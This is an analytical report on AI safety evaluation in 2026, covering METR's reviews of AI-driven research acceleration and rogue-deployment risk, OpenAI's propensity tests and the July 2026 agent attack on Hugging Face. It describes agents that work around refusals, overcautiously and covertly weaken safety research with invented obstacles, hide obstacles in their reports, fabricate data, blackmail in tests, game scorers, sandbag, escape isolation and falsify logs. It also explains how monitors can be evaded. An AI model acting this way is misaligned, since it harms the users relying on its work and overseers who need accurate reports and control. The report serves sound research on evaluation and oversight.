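METR's plausible range is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate of progress. If the normal yearly gain is 9-fold, as in Anthropic's example, the low end would give a gain of about 17-fold and the high end 729-fold. The lower figure from including all developers is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR also warns that the earlier period may have been unusually slow and that the benchmarks cover well-specified tasks, whose connection to broader abilities is uncertain.

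METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of it, but thinks other factors probably contributed when it began in late 2025. Most of the benefit came from AI assisting researchers. METR found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training by itself, though there were signs it might soon.

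Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, in a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR.

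This is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but not against showing it to a government in confidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand the full report. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold.

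Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9 with a system card that did not treat the threshold as met. Mowshowitz (2026) objected to that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. But on November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

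The two positions are compatible if the system card concerned only the model Anthropic was releasing. Because the policy says "observe or expect", Anthropic could meet the threshold by expecting progress to double, even though METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, could not show whether it had. An expectation gives earlier warning than a measurement, but it also gives the company more freedom to decide when it has met the threshold. Anthropic could arguably have made the same declaration in August, when its private estimate was already close to 2.

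### Why the tests no longer rule a danger out

A test can rule out a danger by showing that the model clearly lacks an ability the danger requires. If an agent cannot complete a one-day research project, even with good tools and repeated attempts, it cannot replace a research team. However, an agent that completes the project may still be unable to run a laboratory for a year. When models pass nearly all the tasks, the developer can no longer rule out the danger and has to estimate how large it is.

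Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer register improvements, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company adopted the third version of its policy in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the new version puts less emphasis on thresholds that tests rule in or out, and more on overall assessments of risk. Anthropic says it made the change because AI is developing too fast to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

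Google DeepMind has addressed the problem partly by adding Tracked Capability Levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the company begins assessing and reducing a risk at these levels, before a model reaches a critical level. In August, OpenAI dealt with uncertainty in another way, by announcing the possible Critical rating when it could not rule it out.

Developers also rely more on opinion once tests stop being informative. In February, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of automating research. Its case relied heavily on evidence that METR describes as non-public: test suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of staff. METR (2026) reviewed the case in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research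 had shown that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

METR also objected to the structure of Anthropic's argument, which overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. This possibility became the central issue by November. METR still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Because an assessment can reach the right conclusion from inadequate evidence, one correct conclusion is little reason to trust the next assessment.

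Mowshowitz describes the process as collecting data and then deciding by "vibes", though he accepts that most of the decisions are good. It is harder to hold developers to account for these judgments when the thresholds also change. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's models may provide significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

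### What crossing a threshold requires

When a model crosses a threshold, developers mainly respond with security measures, which make the model harder to steal, and deployment measures, which make it harder to misuse. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced its framework, it said its safeguards would focus primarily on these two areas. The current version uses the same two headings, including for machine learning research and misalignment. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra's tool use comes closer to supervising an agent, but it is not a human checkpoint.

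This emphasis makes sense for threats from malicious users. If a criminal uses an agent to attack a hospital, asking the user to approve every step would not help, because the criminal would approve them. In automated research, however, the agents work for the developer, whose staff would have a reason to refuse a harmful step, so a human checkpoint could help.

Anthropic's policy doesn't require such a checkpoint, even for automated research. Its planned responses include ambitious security projects, systematic tests of its models' tendencies, and a goal it calls "eyes on everything". To meet that goal, it would log all critical AI development and review the logs afterwards, largely with AI, for security threats and concerning behaviour by people or AI systems.

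Code review comes closest to a checkpoint. Anthropic recommends it to the whole industry as one way to limit sabotage by AI, and its August report lists reviews of proposed code changes among the measures that can block an action. A change must wait until a reviewer accepts it, but the policy does not require the reviewer to be human.

The policy reserves some decisions about models and reports for people, but not decisions about an agent's individual steps. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer approve each Risk Report and decide whether the company's plans to develop or release models are adequate. If a report covering a model past the research threshold is heavily redacted, an outside reviewer must also receive a nearly complete version and publish an opinion. This review would give outsiders a better check on Anthropic's reasoning, but one approval could still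 cover millions of unsupervised runs.

Anthropic has made one commitment to delay development and release. It applies if Anthropic has, or is about to develop, a model beyond the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so it offers little protection in a close race.

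## OpenAI's tests of what its agents tend to do

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI published several large tests of what its agents tend to do, which capability thresholds do not address. The tests measured, among other things, how often the agents worked around a refusal and how often they left problems out of their reports.

### How a propensity test works

The tester gives the agent a legitimate task in a situation that also offers an opportunity to misbehave. The same model can behave differently between runs, so the tester repeats the situation many times. A person or another model then judges which runs contain misbehaviour, and the share that do is an estimate of the agent's propensity to misbehave in that situation.

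To find out why an agent misbehaves, testers also compare versions of a situation that differ in one feature. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, did this with GPT-6 Astra in a simulated research task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs. In another 20,000 runs, the instructions explained what harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified none. At the original rate there would have been about 34 cases, so the explanation almost certainly caused the drop.

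The best-known early study of this kind is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, from June 2025. The researchers put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Most of the models attempted blackmail in at least some runs, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of its runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals.

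Later that summer, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported on tests that Anthropic and OpenAI had run on each other's models for tendencies such as self-preservation and flattery. OpenAI and Apollo also tested for "covert actions", which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task, and found them in leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. By 2026, OpenAI was testing more ordinary temptations, such as getting around a blocked command. Its newer models resist many but not all of these.

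### Working around a refusal

OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the other safeguards that normally surround the models.

| Opportunity | What counts as misbehaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic reviewer has just refused a command | Retrying a similar command or getting round the reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| The agent meets a warning, such as an access error | Looking for another way past it | 64% | 19% |
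| A very hard hacking exercise has off-limits systems nearby | Attacking those systems | 55.4% | 0% |
| A message board contains improper instructions | Following them | 52% | 0% |
| Office tasks come with ambiguous instructions | Unauthorised payments, leaked data and similar harm | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI wrote the first two tests after it finished training Astra, so Astra could not have been trained on them. It built the hacking test after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on similar traps, although it does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

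The office tests also covered OpenAI's confirmation policy, a set of instructions to its deployed agents on when to stop and get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. The policy helped most with Sol, the model that behaved worst. Sol's rate of misbehaviour fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's overall rate barely changed, from 3.4% to 3.0%. The policy depended on the agent to recognise when to stop, which may be why some harm remained.

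An agent may also ask for approval and then not wait for it. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often asked the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, its written reasoning showed that it knew no person had replied.

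Clear instructions reduced the problem about thirtyfold with almost no downside. For the remaining cases, a checkpoint would be more reliable if the harness enforced the pause, because the agent could not mistake an automated message for approval. The institute's results also cast some doubt on OpenAI's account of steady improvement. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that Astra completed a simulated attack in 29.2% of the institute's runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. These figures probably come from a different version of the test, but the newer model was clearly worse on this measure.

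### Weaker work on safety research

On November 4, 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, about a tendency its staff had noticed when using GPT-6 Astra in their own work. The Chinese technology news site IT之家's report, *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, dates the discovery to August 20, two weeks before Astra's release. Researchers complained that Astra added unnecessary preconditions, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project on evaluating sabotage by models made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

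OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks to test the complaint. The code in each pair was technically identical, but OpenAI changed the variable and function names, comments and documentation so that one task looked like safety research and the other like research to make models more capable. It then scored the work against a list of items the model could not see. Astra completed roughly 40% fewer items under the safety framing (about 10%, compared with about 16% under the capabilities framing). Sol performed essentially the same under both.

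Some of the gap came from open refusals, so OpenAI removed those runs, followed by two further groups.

| Runs included | Gap between the framings |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 percentage points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without runs whose reasoning contained a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also without runs whose reasoning contained even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

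Ethical doubt is therefore closely associated with the weaker work, even when the model never wrote that it would hold back. The doubt may not have caused the weaker work, though, because the runs with doubts may have differed in other ways, and written reasoning is an incomplete record of how a model reaches an answer.

OpenAI also looked at how its employees used Astra in Codex, its coding agent. Astra explicitly decided in its reasoning to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. Ethical doubt appeared in 7.9% of safety requests and 2.9% of capabilities requests. In one case, Astra left part of the requested material out of a data export and decided not to mention this in the summary. The 0.25% is probably a minimum, because most of the gap in the experiment remained after OpenAI removed the runs with explicit decisions.

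OpenAI did not establish the cause. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. One of the automatic graders used then sometimes scored covert underperformance higher than an open refusal or finished work. Another possible cause was a set of training examples that made models more likely to invent restrictions on their permissions. The gap disappeared when OpenAI subtracted the effect of those examples from Astra's weights. However, this isn't a normal training procedure, and other experiments did not show that the examples alone explained the behaviour.

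OpenAI thinks the simplest explanation is excessive caution. Adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by 50%, which is consistent with that explanation. Some safety research also looks harmful on its face, such as training a model to evade a monitor so that researchers can improve the monitor. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities or strategically obstructing safety research, though it could not rule out motives that didn't appear in the written reasoning.

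For many tasks of that kind, OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, likewise says that an aligned model would tell the user it did not want to help. A researcher who gets a refusal can use another model or change the request, but one who gets work that the model has secretly weakened may conclude that a good idea has failed.

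The study also shows a limit of supervision. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and an approval gate would probably have missed it too, because there is nothing to review when an agent leaves something out. Such omissions can also undermine capability tests, which are only reliable if the agent is trying. An agent that held back could seem to be below a threshold it had already reached.

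### Obstacles missing from the finished report

OpenAI has acted on results like these at least once, when it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026) reports that the model had become more willing to mislead users and to go beyond its assigned task without checking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its task and avoiding laziness when the work gets difficult, so training against one fault can make the other worse.

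The models that OpenAI did release, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, had mixed results. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) calls this "blocker deception". Added instructions in Codex substantially reduce it.

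Suppose a manager asks an agent to total a year's sales from twelve monthly files, and the March file is missing. If the agent reports this, the manager can find the file in a few minutes. If it estimates March from the other months and doesn't mention it, the manager receives a complete table with a plausible total. The manager would have to check the original files to discover the estimate, which is most of the work the agent was supposed to save.

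Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes a real case, disclosed by OpenAI, in which a model looking for earnings figures in a California county used an exposed access key without permission. When it still couldn't find the figures, it made them up and presented them as coming from a legitimate source.

Unreported obstacles matter more in longer runs, because a person who is not watching relies on the agent's report to decide what to check. If an agent takes fewer improper actions but also reports its problems less often, it may do less harm while making its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

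Good behaviour of one kind is also a poor predictor of another. The security startup Gray Swan tested how often models game the scorer (reward hacking). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were at 4.1%, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8%. Yet Astra was one of the two models that had become worse at reporting obstacles.

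### Artificial scenarios

OpenAI selected its hacking exercises for their difficulty and repeatedly revised the message-board test to provoke misbehaviour. The rates from those tests are therefore better suited to comparing two models in the same situation. They are not estimates of how often an agent misbehaves in ordinary use, where it rarely meets a situation designed to tempt it.

To test Astra in conditions closer to ordinary use, OpenAI simulated its deployment. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given Codex, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had both models write a new final turn while another model imitated the tools' responses. To check the simulation's realism, OpenAI asked Sol to pick the real record from each pair of real and simulated records. Sol chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

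An automatic monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one run, a user asked for a recurring agent that would repair failing code checks. Without asking, Astra gave that agent every available permission in the connected systems, put it on a schedule and turned off approval for each action, so the agent could act without approval even if a person believed every step required it.

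Astra's rate in the simulation was about half of Sol's, a much smaller improvement than the drops to zero in the narrower tests. Astra's training may have removed particular faults more thoroughly than the general tendency to overstep. The simulation is limited because OpenAI's employees are not typical users, and the company treats the results mainly as evidence about risks inside OpenAI.

A simulation based on old tasks can also miss faults that appear only with new kinds of work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and later restored limited access. This is a sensible way to make tests more realistic, but each new failure has to happen in use before a test can be built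 from it.

### Evaluation awareness

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it said it was being tested. OpenAI has published reasoning in which models speculate about hidden tests. One model, while falsifying a survey, wrote, "This indicates they can't check. So we can lie".

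Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs in the deployment simulation, compared with 2.8% for Sol. In Apollo's tests, Astra's rate reached 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, given this awareness and a testing period of only three days.

OpenAI set aside the simulated tasks in which either model had shown signs of awareness that it was being tested. On the remaining tasks, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so awareness the models expressed does not explain the improvement, though unexpressed awareness still could. Financial Express reports that Astra followed instructions to alter its written reasoning in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol. A model with that much control over its written reasoning may recognise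 a test without mentioning it there.

GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of being aware that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz argues that tests become more misleading over time, so similar scores mean that developers are losing ground. His argument is plausible if awareness makes models behave better, but it can also make them behave worse. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but Anthropic could get it to help by saying it would be graded.

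The same uncertainty affects the UK institute's results. Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated, and it may have attacked outside projects only because it believed they were not real. The institute has begun follow-up experiments on this. It also notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they overstepped their limits. An agent that behaves badly only when it believes it is being tested is still dangerous if it can mistake a real environment for a test.

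### Rare events

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss something that happens rarely. If an agent misbehaves at a rate p and its runs are independent, the probability of seeing no misbehaviour in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn). Setting this equal to 0.05, whose natural logarithm is about −3, gives p ≈ 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n runs without a failure. After a thousand such runs, the true rate could still be about 3 per 1,000, though it may be far lower.

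| Clean result | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 100 runs | 3 in 100 |
| 1,000 runs | 3 in 1,000 |
| Apollo's 20,000 runs with the harm explained | 1.5 in 10,000 |
| OpenAI's 54,218 simulated tasks, for the most serious category | 5.5 in 100,000 |

In the simulation, the monitor flagged no actions in the most serious category, those that form part of a broader misaligned plan. A company that ran a million similar tasks could still see up to about 55 such actions, or about 110 if the monitor caught only half of them. A tester would need 30,000 runs without a harmful attempt to show that an agent makes one less than once in 10,000 runs, which is agent A's rate in the earlier example.

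Astra falsified labels in 0.17% of Apollo's ordinary runs, so a test of 100 runs would have had about an 84% chance of finding no cases. Readers also need to know the sample size, which developers don't always publish. In Fortune (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy criticise the Astra card for omitting the number of items in its internal test of false statements.

OpenAI accepts that a model with no failures in testing may still violate restrictions elsewhere, so it avoids relying on propensity alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, including isolation and monitoring, so that one can limit the harm if another fails. Monitoring after release covers far more runs than laboratory testing can, which makes rare failures easier to find, but by then they may affect real users.

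## METR's review of agents inside four AI companies

Capability and propensity tests mostly examine a model by itself, but the damage an agent can do also depends on what it can access and how it is supervised. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on May 19, 2026, assesses capability, propensity, access and supervision together for agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally.

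METR examined whether those agents could start a rogue deployment, which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. If an agent that an employee left running overnight secretly started other agents on the company's computers, those other agents would be a rogue deployment. The employee's agent would not be one, even if nobody watched it.

### How METR carried out the review

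The review covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which non-public details could be published, and then wrote the public report.

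METR assessed companies instead of single models because it wants to repeat the review at regular intervals, whether or not a company is about to release something. It sorted the evidence into three parts.

| Part | Question | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Means | What harmful actions could the agents take? | Capability |
| Motive | Might they attempt such actions? | Propensity |
| Opportunity | Could an attempt succeed, given the safeguards? | Supervision and security |

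These correspond to the three rates in the earlier example of agents A and B, so the risk would stay low if any one of them were near zero. However, METR reached its conclusion by judgment rather than by such a calculation. The parts also overlap, since an agent's chance of staying hidden depends on both its skill and how closely anyone is monitoring it.

### Means: strong engineers with poor judgment

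Agents were already doing significant engineering work at the companies. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), written for its supporters, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. The MirrorCode benchmark requires agents to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents completed some tasks in it that would take a person weeks.

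An agent recreating a program can compare its version with the original, correct it and try again. Agents did much worse without such quick feedback. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made no money in any of its four runs.

Keeping a rogue deployment hidden is closer to the second kind of work. An agent cannot practise by trial and error inside a company, because one mistake may expose it. It would have to stay unnoticed in several sets of company records and, if somebody became suspicious, withstand an investigation that compared them. METR found agents significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary. Some gave incoherent justifications for their actions. An agent that can finish a two-week programming project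 might therefore still be unable to hide a rogue deployment for that long.

### Motive: cheating on hard tasks

METR looked mainly at what agents had done in real use and in its own capability tests, which it had not designed to provoke misbehaviour. It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment or to propensity benchmarks, the kind of test OpenAI relied on in the autumn.

Agents often cheated in those tests. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter, reports that 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. METR describes this figure as a minimum. It covers only runs that appeared to succeed, so the share of all attempts that involved cheating could be higher or lower. The rate also varied greatly with difficulty. METR found, as quoted by 80,000 Hours, that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game the scorer in about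 80% of attempts at one programming task when METR made it hard enough.

The UK AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in its own cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, although nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The institute found no clear link between capability and cheating, and attributed much of the difference in rates to how developers trained the models. This supports METR's decision to assess means and motive separately.

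Cheating on a test is much less serious than starting a rogue deployment, but both could have the same cause. 80,000 Hours argues that training rewards models for appearing to finish a task, and that agents usually have a limited budget of computing power. An agent that is running out might take more without permission. In one of METR's tests, Opus 4.6 was supposed to use a particular older model through an account that had no credit left. The agent noted that the scorer checked only the answers, searched the internet for a free model and used that instead. It didn't need to want power or independence to look for resources that nobody had given it.

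### The 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, confirming the number in press coverage of the report.

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's tests of the companies' models | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies in the review, anonymously | 2 |

METR scored each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). It found both in 25 incidents, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review. In one case that 80,000 Hours describes, an agent obtained the answer key to its problem and submitted a slightly worse answer because a perfect one might look suspicious.

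No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents if companies had applied it. A user who reads only the finished work is much less likely to catch an incident, at least in the five most deceptive cases.

The list of incidents does not show how often agents misbehave. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests and chose the most interesting after a quick review, and nobody knows how many ordinary runs took place alongside the public cases. The large number of incidents from Anthropic does not mean that its models are worse, since its system cards may describe more incidents in enough detail to include. METR also cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

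METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to finish, or to appear to finish. It knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. There is therefore strong evidence that agents have a motive to cheat, but only weak evidence of any more ambitious motive. This difference affects how a rogue deployment might behave, because an agent that takes extra computing power to complete a task has little reason to resist a shutdown once the task is over.

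In June, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found the highest rate of cheating of any public model it had tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR took some comfort from how obvious the cheating was, since more serious problems would probably be visible too. It warned that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. Astra's much lower rates in OpenAI's tests could mean that it learned to do this, though the more natural explanation is that its training worked. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore proposes that assessors examine whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment.

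### Opportunity: broad permissions and imperfect monitoring

An agent inside an AI company may be able to start a small rogue deployment without breaking into anything. According to 80,000 Hours, an agent working for an employee can usually use that employee's normal tools, including those that start jobs on the company's cloud computers. It also says that most people who use agents at technology companies turn on auto-approval, although AI companies may be more careful. With auto-approval on, an agent can use a researcher's permissions without a person approving each action.

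Companies kept human approval for a few especially sensitive steps. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two people had to approve access to model weights, and Google DeepMind planned a similar rule. An agent with one employee's permissions would have to persuade someone else to get the weights. This requirement is practical because requests for the weights are presumably much rarer than the ordinary commands an agent runs.

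For most other actions, the companies relied on monitoring. METR found that the companies' systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. A METR researcher who spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring from inside estimated that it could miss individual actions but would catch a sustained effort within days or weeks.

A monitor that misses most suspicious actions can still catch an agent that has to take many of them. Suppose it has a 5% chance of detecting each action, independently of the others. An agent that takes three such actions has an 86% chance of going undetected (0.95^3), while one that takes 50 has about an 8% chance (0.95^50). A small deployment is therefore much easier to hide than a large one. This calculation fails if the agent finds a single gap that hides everything it does, because the misses are then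 no longer independent.

METR's main reason for optimism about monitoring was that the best models still had to write out their reasoning in ordinary language to solve hard problems, so a monitor could read a plan before the agent had finished carrying it out. The companies also told METR that they had not intentionally trained this reasoning to look legible, which makes it less likely to have been written just to look good to a reader. In the UK institute's tests, however, the models did not flag their cheating in their reasoning, so a monitor has to judge the agent's actions for itself.

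The monitor is usually another AI model. Chris Painter, METR's president, told a US Senate subcommittee on September 30 that in many cases agents act too fast and in too great a volume for people to supervise them in detail (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). People get involved mainly when the monitor raises an alarm, so they can stop only what it detects.

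### A small rogue deployment, but not a robust one

METR concluded that agents inside the companies in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

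The word "plausibly" is important because METR did not find a rogue deployment at any of the companies or say that one was likely. 80,000 Hours leaves the word out when it summarises the conclusion, which makes the finding sound more certain than it was.

Still, the possibility of even a small deployment means that a company has to show that its safeguards work. 80,000 Hours argues that until 2026, a developer could instead say with confidence that its agents were too unreliable to run one, whatever their motives and however weak the safeguards. A small deployment could also do harm before anyone found it, for example by leaving a weakness in the company's software for later use.

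The finding about robustness means that people could still regain control, so METR's results did not imply that the companies had to stop using agents. But a company can start investigating or trying to shut agents down only after somebody notices a problem, so its ability to regain control is less useful if it reacts late. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were behind the July attack on Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

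METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months unless alignment, security and monitoring improved, a condition quoted in Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*. Anthropic and OpenAI have released several more capable models since March, so the reassuring part of METR's conclusion is the part most likely to be out of date. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

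### What the companies could withhold

The companies could not veto the public report, and METR sent them a draft a week before publication only as a courtesy. METR had worse terms for some later work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument in October. Anthropic had the right to block its publication or redact any part, but made no redactions. Anthropic did use its right to redact METR's November assessment.

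The companies could still remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers cannot tell which of the four supervised its agents best.

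Any company could also have quietly withdrawn from the exercise before approving the use of its information. Outsiders cannot know whether a fifth company did so, and a company with worse results would have had more reason to withdraw. METR says it designed the process partly to protect its working relationships with developers, on which its access depends. It stands by its conclusions but wants clearer disclosure rules for future assessments.

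The results also apply only to agents that AI companies use themselves. A customer's agent may have less valuable access, but the customer may also have no monitoring team, so METR's conclusion could be too pessimistic or too optimistic for other workplaces. People outside the AI companies still have a stake in how these companies use agents. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares the July attack to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people on the ground.

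## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, four months after the period METR reviewed, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. OpenAI didn't know what the agents were doing, but it had started them and knew they were running, so they were not a rogue deployment in METR's strict sense.

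On August 26, OpenAI published a detailed account of the attack, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside one, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three work for METR, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### How a test became an attack

From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent must break into software through one specified flaw. To measure the models' full capability, OpenAI switched off safeguards that its customers' versions have. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and had never intended to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

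Some of the exercises were impossible because the specified flaw did not offer a way in. ExploitGym estimates that this is true of 30–40% of them. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the exercises, or 22%. Both figures could be right if agents sometimes reached the answer to an impossible exercise by another route.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other, but they broke out, and some falsified parts of the records of their actions. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face by then. The agents reached private datasets, credentials and source code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

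The impossible tasks were a major cause. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The attack supports two very different estimates of how likely the agents were to misbehave. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 3.5% of them attacked Hugging Face. But of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined in. The second figure is more relevant because it counts only agents that had the chance to join. It probably overstates the danger from an average agent, though, because most agents on the board had impossible tasks and had already looked for a way to cheat.

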